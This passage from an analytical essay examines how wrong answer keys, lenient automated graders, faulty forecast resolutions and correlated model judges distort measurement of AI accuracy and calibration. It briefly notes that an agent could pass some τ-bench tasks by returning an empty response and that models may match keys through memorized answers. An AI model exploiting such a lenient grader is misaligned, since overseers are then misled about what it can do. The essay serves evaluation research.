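The third approach takes much less work when models already do well on a test, because few questions need checking. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) applied it to fifteen older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Many researchers considered these benchmarks finished. Leading models had reached 90% or 95% on them, and researchers usually assumed that the remaining "errors" were mostly faults in the questions or the key. The team gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key where it was wrong and removed bad questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score should be possible.

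| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected | Share of model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the team removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to 26. Bad questions were therefore about twelve times as common as good questions with a wrong answer in the key.

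The old assumption was about half right. On GSM8K, the average model made 10.1 errors before the revision and 5.2 after it, so roughly half of its apparent failures were real. On Winograd, nearly all of the apparent failures were real. Most of the models got a Winograd question wrong about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The question asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

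After removing the spurious failures, the team could see patterns in the real ones. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models usually named the first. The team generated more questions of this form, and each of the three failed on over 85% of them. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a quotient that was already a whole number. It correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then added one more with the explanation that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A score of 95% on the original test did not reveal these failures, which matter a great deal to anyone relying on a model's 99% confidence.

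Vendrow and colleagues say that their error counts are lower bounds, since the method can't find a faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. In GSM8K, 27 of the 300 questions were faulty, but the average model was marked wrong on only about five of them. On the other 22 or so, it gave the answer in the key despite the fault. A review of one average model's failures would therefore have found fewer than a fifth of the faulty questions.

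A model can agree with the key on a faulty question because it read an ambiguous sentence the way its author meant it. It can also have memorized the answer. Gema and colleagues found that on MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, some models matched the key at least as often when the question was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that the models had seen the answers in training. A review of failures will never find faulty questions on which the models matched the key, and adding more models helps only if the new ones haven't seen the answers.

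The platinum benchmarks are also small. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on the 273 remaining SVAMP questions, which by the rule of three is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.1%. Testing a claim of 99.9% accuracy requires thousands of questions as well as an accurate answer key.

### When the key is a program

Coding benchmarks usually have no written answers. Instead, a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. These tests can err in either direction, and false alarms, which are rare with a written key, can be common. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, who published a checklist for agent benchmarks in July 2025, found that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, had too few test cases. KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, didn't test unusual inputs and memory layouts, so it overestimated how often the code was correct by about 31%. On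 τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent could pass some tasks by returning an empty response.

Reviewing failures won't find any of these faults, because the faulty solutions all passed. The auditor also needs to examine a random sample of passes. Lenient tests distort calibration in a more dangerous direction than a wrong written key does, because they make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

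Automated graders can also become inaccurate after someone has checked them. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. When those sites changed, the grader could no longer find the page elements it checked. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the grader therefore understated performance on web-browser tasks by 28%.

### The disputed key of Humanity's Last Exam

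Humanity's Last Exam has had more scrutiny than most tests. It is also the benchmark on which models' stated confidence has attracted the most attention, so errors in its answer key matter especially for calibration.

The design of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) makes wrong answers in the key more likely. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question could go to human review only if leading models failed to give the contributor's answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions had a wrong answer in the key, that models solved 80% of the sound questions, and that they never gave the same wrong answer as the key. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones would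 pass, raising the faulty share from 5% to 21% before human review. Reviewers would then have to find the faults in questions chosen for being hard.

Several groups have since checked the answer key. In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The organizers also ran their own audits, which Scale Labs describes in terms of "expert disagreement" with the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions before using them. The largest effort, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewed all 2,500 questions.

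| Audit | Questions | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer probably wrong | About 30% |
| Scale Labs | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | About 18% |
| Scale Labs | Public set | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | Answer wrong or physically impossible | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | Question or answer changed | Roughly 26% |

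The estimates depend heavily on whose judgment is final. The organizers' own figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to reject a question. The physics figure comes from 16 of 99 questions, so chance alone leaves a range of about 10% to 25%, and the sample included only questions that require several steps of reasoning. It seems safe to say that the key is wrong or disputed for at least one question in ten, but I would not put much weight on a more exact figure.

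The last row is an inference from published scores. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question and answer, ran several models eight times on each question, and had another group of reviewers make the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain. The 1,143 overstates the number of wrong answers, because many of the revisions changed only the answer's explanation, which isn't scored. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 points overall and by 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones are about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share.

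Repairing the key also reduced the models' measured calibration error. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 45 points to 36 on the full set and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. The error fell by 7 to 10 points on the full set for all seven models compared, leaving errors of 32 to 63 points. Most of the overconfidence measured on this benchmark therefore seems to be real, although faults among the 689 uncertain questions may explain some of the remaining error.

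The repaired answers may also need checking, because every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the whole set. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on the changed questions after the repair and 43% on the whole set. The reason may be harmless: sound questions got into the exam by being too hard for the models of the time, whereas a question with a wrong answer got in however easy it was. But models also helped to propose the repairs, and if the experts favoured those proposals, the new key may share some of the models' mistakes. Zhai and colleagues guarded against this by having two expert teams propose repairs independently and by refusing to treat agreement among models as proof. A check of the revised answers by experts who had seen no model output would help to show which explanation is right.

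### Questions with no single right answer

Some questions can't be labeled correctly, however careful the labeler is. One GSM8K problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A picture question asks whether a baby is wearing socks when you can't tell from the picture. Gema and colleagues found an MMLU question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties on which two reputable sources gave conflicting evidence.

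How often reviewers can't tell whether an answer is right depends on the subject. Among the questions on Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first check, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. An auditor in those fields can report only a range for the error rate, with the lower limit found by treating every undecided answer as right and the upper limit by treating every one as wrong. With 689 of 2,500 questions undecided, the range is 28 percentage points wide.

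Some ambiguous questions are easy to fix. Vendrow and colleagues expanded the list of acceptable answers for their reading tests, so that a model could answer "five" where the key had "5". Other questions need rewriting, and Zhai and colleagues rewrote them where they could do so without changing what they were meant to test. When neither fix is possible, most auditors leave the question out. When Northcutt and colleagues computed corrected accuracy, for instance, they ignored images on which reviewers could not agree on one label.

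### Whether removing disputed questions flatters the model

Removing disputed questions can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because they are often the hard ones and the remaining test is easier. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. It gets 897 of 900 clear questions right, and 80 of its answers to the 100 disputed questions match the key. Its recorded accuracy is 97.7%, so it looks overconfident. If the auditor drops the disputed questions, its accuracy rises to 99.7% and it looks slightly underconfident.

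The objection applies most strongly to reviews of model failures. These reviews inspect only the questions that some model failed, so a faulty question that every model "passed" stays in the benchmark and counts in the models' favor. Removing faulty questions therefore mostly removes recorded failures. The platinum revisions are open to this bias because they removed far more questions than they corrected, and Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that bad questions may remain among those they didn't inspect.

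They defend the removals by arguing that many of the questions had no correct answer. Marking a model wrong for failing to guess whether there were ten stalls or twenty doesn't measure its arithmetic. That is a good reason to drop such a question from a test of ability, but a weaker reason to drop it from a test of calibration, because a well-calibrated model's confidence should be lower when a question has no clear answer.

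Zhai and colleagues found that each model's confidence on questions with faulty wording rose by only 2 to 11 points after the wording was repaired. The difference may be small partly because many of the faults were minor notation errors that didn't obscure the meaning. If models are also only slightly less confident on questions that really are unanswerable, then removing those questions takes some of the models' worst overconfidence out of the results.

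An auditor can limit the bias by fixing the rules for removal in advance and hiding the models' answers and confidence from the reviewers. Reviewing a random sample of the questions that passed, under the same rules, shows how many faulty ones remain. The auditor should then report the calibration table with and without the disputed questions, along with the model's average confidence on the ones removed. In the example above, this would show that the model gave 99% confidence on 100 questions that experts couldn't settle, which readers can't see from the 99.7% figure.

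## Finding how often forecasting questions are resolved wrongly

A resolver answers a forecasting question only after its deadline, whereas a benchmark's answer key exists before any model sees the questions.

### How resolutions go wrong

Sometimes everyone agrees on the facts, but the criteria are too vague to settle the question. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the dispute over whether the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. Traders proposed and challenged both answers before a vote settled on "no".

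In other cases the criteria are clear but the evidence is missing. The agency named in the question may stop publishing its figures, or the resolver may rely on a source that the criteria don't allow. A resolver who finds no report of an event can also record "no" when the event did happen. Where a platform settles disputes by vote, the voters can pick the wrong outcome.

Some questions should be annulled, meaning the platform withdraws them without recording an outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of a Polymarket question about the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The organizers declared both Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi winners, but the question allowed only one winning answer.

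### An audit of 100 questions

The audit by Bosse and colleagues is a rare direct measurement of how often forecasting questions are resolved wrongly. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro voted on each of the 1,499 questions, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, joined in on the 131 where they disagreed. The system recorded 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5.

The expert who checked a random 100 of them spent an average of 13 minutes on each question, or about 22 hours in total, even with AI assistance. Of the four errors, one was a "yes" that should have been "no", one was the reverse, and two were questions that should have been annulled.

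The estimated error rate is 4.9% instead of 4% because Bosse and colleagues start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one error and one correct resolution to the sample, giving 5 errors in 102. With so few errors, the 95% interval is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%. Any mistakes by the expert would also distort the estimate.

### Which forecasts these questions can test

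The false alarm rate matters most for low forecasts, but the 4.9% figure combines it with other errors. If the audited questions had the same mix of outcomes as the full set, the true answer was "no" for about 69 of them and "yes" for 28.

One false "yes" among 69 is a raw rate of 1.4%. The method that gave 4.9% overall gives an estimated false alarm rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 7.7%. For the miss rate, one false "no" among 28 gives an estimate of 6.7%, with an interval of 0.8% to 18%. The estimated measurement floor is therefore about 3%, but it could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 8% because the false alarm rate is uncertain.

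If the system had recorded the two missed annulments as "yes", and the analyst counted them as false alarms, the upper end of the interval for the false alarm rate would rise to about 12%.

The table shows the record a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at the low end, middle and high end of the original interval, with the miss rate held at 6.7%.

| Forecast | False alarm rate 0.3% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
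|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 50.5% |

For forecasts of 20%, false alarms shift the recorded frequency by less than 5 points. With enough of these questions, we could therefore detect that a forecaster's 20% events really happen 35% of the time. But we can't use them to check forecasts of 1%, because a recorded frequency of 4% or even 8% would be compatible with perfect calibration.

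High forecasts are also hard to test, because the audit included too few true events to pin down the miss rate. With a false alarm rate of 2.8%, events with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 95% could be recorded as happening anywhere from 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the miss rate.

Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing agents to choose events with a probability between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, so they didn't design the set for forecasts as extreme as 0.1%. Testing those forecasts requires different questions and a much larger audit. By the rule of three, showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 questions whose correct answer is "no" and finding none resolved as "yes". At 13 minutes per question, that would take 650 hours.

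The error rate also depends on the subject. Bosse and colleagues point out that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. A set consisting only of such prominent events would probably have a floor below 3%, but it would need its own audit.

### How missing evidence becomes a "no"

For obscure events, a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the event didn't happen. One of the 1,499 questions was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under particular executive orders. The answer was in a searchable database, but most current agents struggle with search forms, pages that load content on a click, and long PDF files. The Gemini agents got the question wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

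*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events. Each model received the same retrieved sources and had to answer yes or no. The best method of combining their answers matched Kalshi's resolution 83.4% of the time.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*'s 51st season. He did, but none of the ten retrieved sources mentioned him, so all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level. It did, but the sources contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no". On a third question, the models correctly worked out that a budget bill would probably cut enough from Medicaid to meet the criteria, but they answered "no" because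 no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Every mistake that Kota examines in this much detail is a real event that the models recorded as "no".

Taking a majority vote of the three models helped very little. The vote was right 82.9% of the time, but would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When all three agreed, they were wrong on 12% of the questions, and still on 2.1% when their average confidence was high. These models were not the strongest available and could not search further, so 83% is a poor guide to what a good resolver can do today. The kind of mistake they made is more informative, because the much stronger Gemini agents made it too.

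A resolver that defaults to "no" has a high miss rate and a low false alarm rate. Suppose one resolver misses 30% of events but records a false "yes" for only 0.1% of non-events, while another is wrong 3% of the time in both directions. On questions where half the events happen, the first is wrong about 15% of the time and looks much worse. On 1,000 questions about events with a 1% chance, the first records about 7 real events and 1 false one, for an event rate of 0.8%, which is close to the true 1%. The second records about 10 real events and 30 false ones, for a rate of 4%.

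So defaulting to "no" can be a reasonable policy for testing low forecasts, but it makes high forecasts almost untestable, because the first resolver would record events with a 99% chance as happening only 69% of the time. It also hides rare events that aren't widely reported, which only a search for missed events would reveal.

The wording of a question determines which error the resolver's default answer produces. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, has included a question on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record on a certain date. A resolver that answers "no" because it finds no news would wrongly record that the world record had been broken. An analyst studying rare events should therefore define a label of 1 as the rare event happening, whatever the question counts as "yes", and make the resolver's default match the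 status quo.

### Disputed markets

Polymarket uses a separate system, UMA, to resolve its questions. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it in time. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome. Kalshi's own staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases.

Disputes over market outcomes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket, or about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. These figures are not error rates, because traders can challenge a correct outcome, and a wrong one can stand if nobody with money at stake checks it. Measuring the error rate would require an audit of randomly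 chosen markets, including undisputed ones.

Even a small share of disputes can limit how well calibration on rare events can be measured. If every undisputed outcome were right and one dispute in ten ended in a false "yes", the false alarm rate would be about 0.1%, and so would the measurement floor.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. The market resolved "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement, and a large token holder's votes upheld the result after a challenge. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* reports that a market about UFOs also resolved "yes" without evidence for that outcome.

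The incentives may make false alarms more likely on improbable events. A "yes" share bought at 2 cents pays a dollar if the vote goes that way, while a "no" share bought at 98 cents can gain only 2 cents. Anyone hoping to profit from a wrong vote therefore has the most to gain per dollar spent when traders consider the event unlikely. The Defiant (2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that about one dispute in five had at least one voter with a financial interest in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

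Wen and colleagues tested whether language models would reach the same outcomes as UMA. The best model agreed with the final resolution in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets and disagreed in the other 27. The test doesn't show whether the model or UMA was right in those 27 markets. Agreement doesn't prove that the outcome was correct either, because the models could search the web for material published before the vote and may have picked up the prevailing opinion.

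Better wording might not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues showed models only the rules and dates of a set of markets, half of which had later been disputed. The best model correctly classified 57% of the markets as disputed or undisputed, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports, although human experts might spot ambiguities that the models missed.

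The rules can also change after people have made their forecasts. Polymarket can add "Additional context" to a market's rules once trading has begun, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications in a set of 185,550 questions. Even a resolver who applies the new rules correctly can grade an earlier forecast on a different event from the one the forecaster had in mind. An analyst should save the rules as they stood at the time of each forecast and examine any question whose rules later changed.

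### What annulments do to the record

Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write most of the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their own questions should be annulled and present this as a sign of quality. Their estimate is lower than Metaculus's rate, but the difference is not conclusive because the estimate's 95% interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes 8%.

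A bigger concern is that Bosse and colleagues' system rarely annulled the questions it should have. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 questions in the full set should have been annulled, but the system annulled only 5. The Opus agent made all 5 annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. Bosse and colleagues say Gemini tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allow the source. In the audit, the expert annulled one question because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the required data.

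*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, instructs its resolver to accept only explicit evidence and to mark a question as unresolvable whenever it is uncertain. This caution should reduce wrong labels, but it can create a different bias, because explicit evidence that something happened is usually easier to find than evidence that it didn't.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 events happen. A cautious resolver confirms all 10 but can confirm only 600 of the 990 non-events, and annuls the rest. The recorded rate is 10 out of 610, or 1.6%, so a correct forecast of 1% looks too low even though every remaining label is right.

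An analyst who doesn't know why questions were annulled can give only a range, here 1% to 40%, as with benchmark answers that experts can't settle. Even Metaculus's 8% annulment rate would be a problem for rare events, since a true rate of 0.1% would give a range of roughly 0.1% to 8%. To narrow the range, the analyst needs evidence that the annulments had nothing to do with the outcome, for example that a data source closed for unrelated reasons.

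### Market prices in place of outcomes

Many forecasting questions take months or years to resolve, so a benchmark that waits for them can't rank new models quickly. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), half of the benchmark's questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Until the platform resolves a question, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day. It then replaces this score with one based on the outcome.

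Scoring forecasts against the crowd forecast, or price, works well if the price equals the true probability. Let *p* be the true probability, *c* the price and *f* the forecast. The expected squared error against the outcome is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and the squared error against the price is (*f* − *c*)². When *c* = *p*, the two differ only by *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for every forecaster, so their ranking doesn't change.

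Scoring unresolved questions against the market price favors the forecaster closest to that price, even when the price is wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and the market says 3%. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gets a worse score than one who copies the 3%, although the correct forecaster would score better on average once enough such questions resolved. In a calibration table, prices like this would have the same effect as a resolver with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Scores on unresolved questions therefore measure agreement with the market and can't show that a forecaster is better calibrated than the market.

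Entrants in ForecastBench's main tournament may well be copying prices, because ForecastBench gives them a recent price for each of these questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that the results fit parity better than AI superiority and that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to these old forecasts and argued that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting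 independently or repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) then compared entrants with the market using only resolved questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants were given. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the newer price, and 75% no better than the older one.

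These results suggest that most entrants add little to the market price, and that a high score on market questions is weak evidence of independent skill. They don't show that the market is well calibrated for rare events. Half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 1, where a few wrong resolutions matter most. ForecastBench takes its final outcomes from the platforms, so any false "yes" on Polymarket carries over to the benchmark. Anyone using these questions to test very low forecasts would first have to audit the platforms' resolutions.

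## Re-checking labels where errors do most harm

An audit can check some labels more closely than others. When an event is rare, false alarms usually cause most of the measurement error, and they are all among the few items labeled 1, so grading those items again takes little work. Finding events that the first grader missed is much harder, because they could be anywhere among the thousands of items labeled 0.

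### A second look at the recorded events

In the chatbot example, the first reviewer records about 210 events among 10,000 conversations, but only 10 are real. A second reviewer with the same 2% error rates then grades only those 210. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second repeats 2% of the 200 false alarms, or about 4, and confirms nearly all of the real events. The recorded rate falls from 2.1% to about 0.14%.

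Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per forecasting question. At that rate, the 210 checks would take about 45 hours, while regrading all 10,000 conversations would take almost 2,200 hours.

The two reviewers' combined false alarm rate is the product of their separate rates, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. Because both must confirm an event for it to count, the miss rate rises, but only to about 4%. The measurement floor drops from 2% to about 0.04%. A third review of the 14 or so remaining events would take three more hours and leave an expected 0.08 false ones.

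The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on the same arithmetic for HIV tests. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) explains that a diagnosis used to require only two positive tests in a row in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV. Since 2019 WHO has recommended three everywhere, because most testing services now find HIV in fewer than 5% of the people they test. In its model of 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom are infected, two tests produce 48 false diagnoses and three produce about one. Requiring the third test also misses one more infected person. It adds only about $400 to a total cost of $364,000, because so few people test positive twice.

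WHO advises against using the third test as a tiebreaker when the first is positive and the second negative. In one study it cites, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false positive results. In the chatbot example, a tiebreaker would double the false events from 4 to 8 and recover an average of 0.2 real events.

Asking people the same question twice can also serve as a second grading. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner re-examined a claim that some non-citizens vote in US elections. The claim came from a large survey that had asked about 19,000 people for their citizenship in both 2010 and 2012. Of the 105 who said they were non-citizens in 2012, 3 had voted in 2010 according to voter records, but all 3 had said they were citizens that year. None of the 85 who said they were non-citizens both times had voted in 2010.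 Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably zero. The re-check removes the evidence for the original claim, but on its own a count of zero among 85 people is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.5%.

### When graders make the same mistakes

A second look works this well only if the second grader doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose two graders each have a false alarm rate *a*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The chance that both raise a false alarm on the same non-event is

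*a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*).

With *a* at 2% and ρ at 0.2, this is 0.43%, so about 43 false events survive the second look instead of 4.

Two graders would have a correlation of roughly 0.2 if a fifth of their false alarms came from conversations that mislead every grader and the rest were independent. In the chatbot example, each grader would raise 40 false alarms on those shared conversations and 160 on others. The 40 would remain even if every grader had to agree, and there are only about 10 real events. The table shows how many false events would remain under different rules.

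| Rule for recording an event | Independent errors | A fifth of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 200 | 200 |
| Two graders must agree | 4 | 43 |
| Majority of three | 12 | 48 |
| Three graders must agree | 0.08 | 40 |

Requiring a third grader to agree removes nearly all of the remaining false events when errors are independent, but only about 3 of the 43 when some errors are shared. No number of additional graders would remove the other 40.

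Leading model judges can share far more than a fifth of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent judges. If judges of harmful conversations repeated each other's false alarms that often, a second judge would repeat about 128 of the 200. The experiment didn't involve rare events, so the real figure could be quite different.

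A standard formula converts the correlation ρ between *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Two judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and three are equivalent to 1.4. The formula describes how precisely the judges' votes measure an average, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

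Using models from different companies didn't reduce shared errors in the tests. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Using them to re-check labels would throw out many of the real events.

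Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in an older group of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because people also disagreed about many of these sentences. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human annotators also shared errors, but fewer, and were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets.

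Changing the prompt seems to make some difference, though disagreement between agents doesn't show which one was right. Two of Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents had identical prompts and disagreed on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102.

Giving the second grader different evidence is probably more useful. A second agent that runs the same searches will miss the same sanctions decision, which a person would find by opening the sanctions database. WHO similarly advises countries to check which HIV tests react falsely to the same samples before choosing three products. For model judges, that check requires a set of items with trustworthy labels, because comparing the judges only with each other can't reveal the mistakes they all make. Methods that estimate error rates without any true labels have the same problem.

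### Searching for missed events

The first reviewer labels about 9,790 of the 10,000 conversations 0. With a 2% miss rate, probably none of these contains a real event, but an auditor who doesn't know the miss rate can't assume that. To rule out missed events at a rate of one in 2,000 conversations, half the true event rate, the auditor must check about 6,000 of them and find no events (by the rule of three). At 13 minutes each, this takes 1,300 hours, nearly 30 times as long as re-checking the recorded events.

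The figure of 6,000 applies to a claim about the chatbot in general. For a claim about only these 10,000 conversations, about 4,400 checks are enough, because they cover a large part of the record.

Testing the grader on known events takes much less work. If it catches 30 out of 30 real events from another source, its miss rate is probably below 10%. But known events tend to be the ones that were easy to notice, so the grader may do worse on the others.

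An auditor who only wants a good estimate of the overall rate should use very few human labels to measure how often the grader misses events. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a fixed number of human-labeled items between events and non-events. For a grader whose two error rates are equal, the paper's rule of thumb is 1/*q* − 1 non-events for each event, where *q* is the recorded rate. At a recorded rate of 2.1%, that is about 47 to 1. But the rule substitutes the recorded rate for the true rate, which doesn't work when the true rate is below the measurement floor. With the true rate of 0.1%, the paper's full formula for the uncertainty gives about 1,000 to 1.

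### Sampling negatives by suspicion

An auditor who wants to find missed events can give a high chance of selection to the items most likely to be missed events, such as those a model judge scored just below the threshold for a flag or those a user complained about. The other items get a low chance of selection.

The raw results of such a sample are misleading, as medical researchers have long known. Doctors often perform a definitive but invasive test mainly on patients whose first test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls the resulting distortion partial verification bias. If researchers leave out the unchecked patients, the first test appears to miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than it really does.

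*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. Three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

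The correction weights each finding by one divided by its chance of selection. It is right on average, but a single finding with a large weight can dominate the result. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected detection rate would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, which one case missed by the test would have reduced to 70%.

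The same thing would happen with the chatbot. Suppose the auditor checks all of the 490 most suspicious negatives and one in 30 of the other 9,300, for a total of 800 checks and about 173 hours. The suspicious group contains two real events. If the other group's sample contains none, the estimate is 2 missed events. If it contains one, that event counts as 30 and the estimate rises to 32, three times the number of events already on record. If exactly one event is hidden among the 9,300, the audit will estimate that group's total as 0 in 29 cases out of 30 and as 30 in the other. Even if the sample of 310 contains no events, the group could still contain up to about 90.

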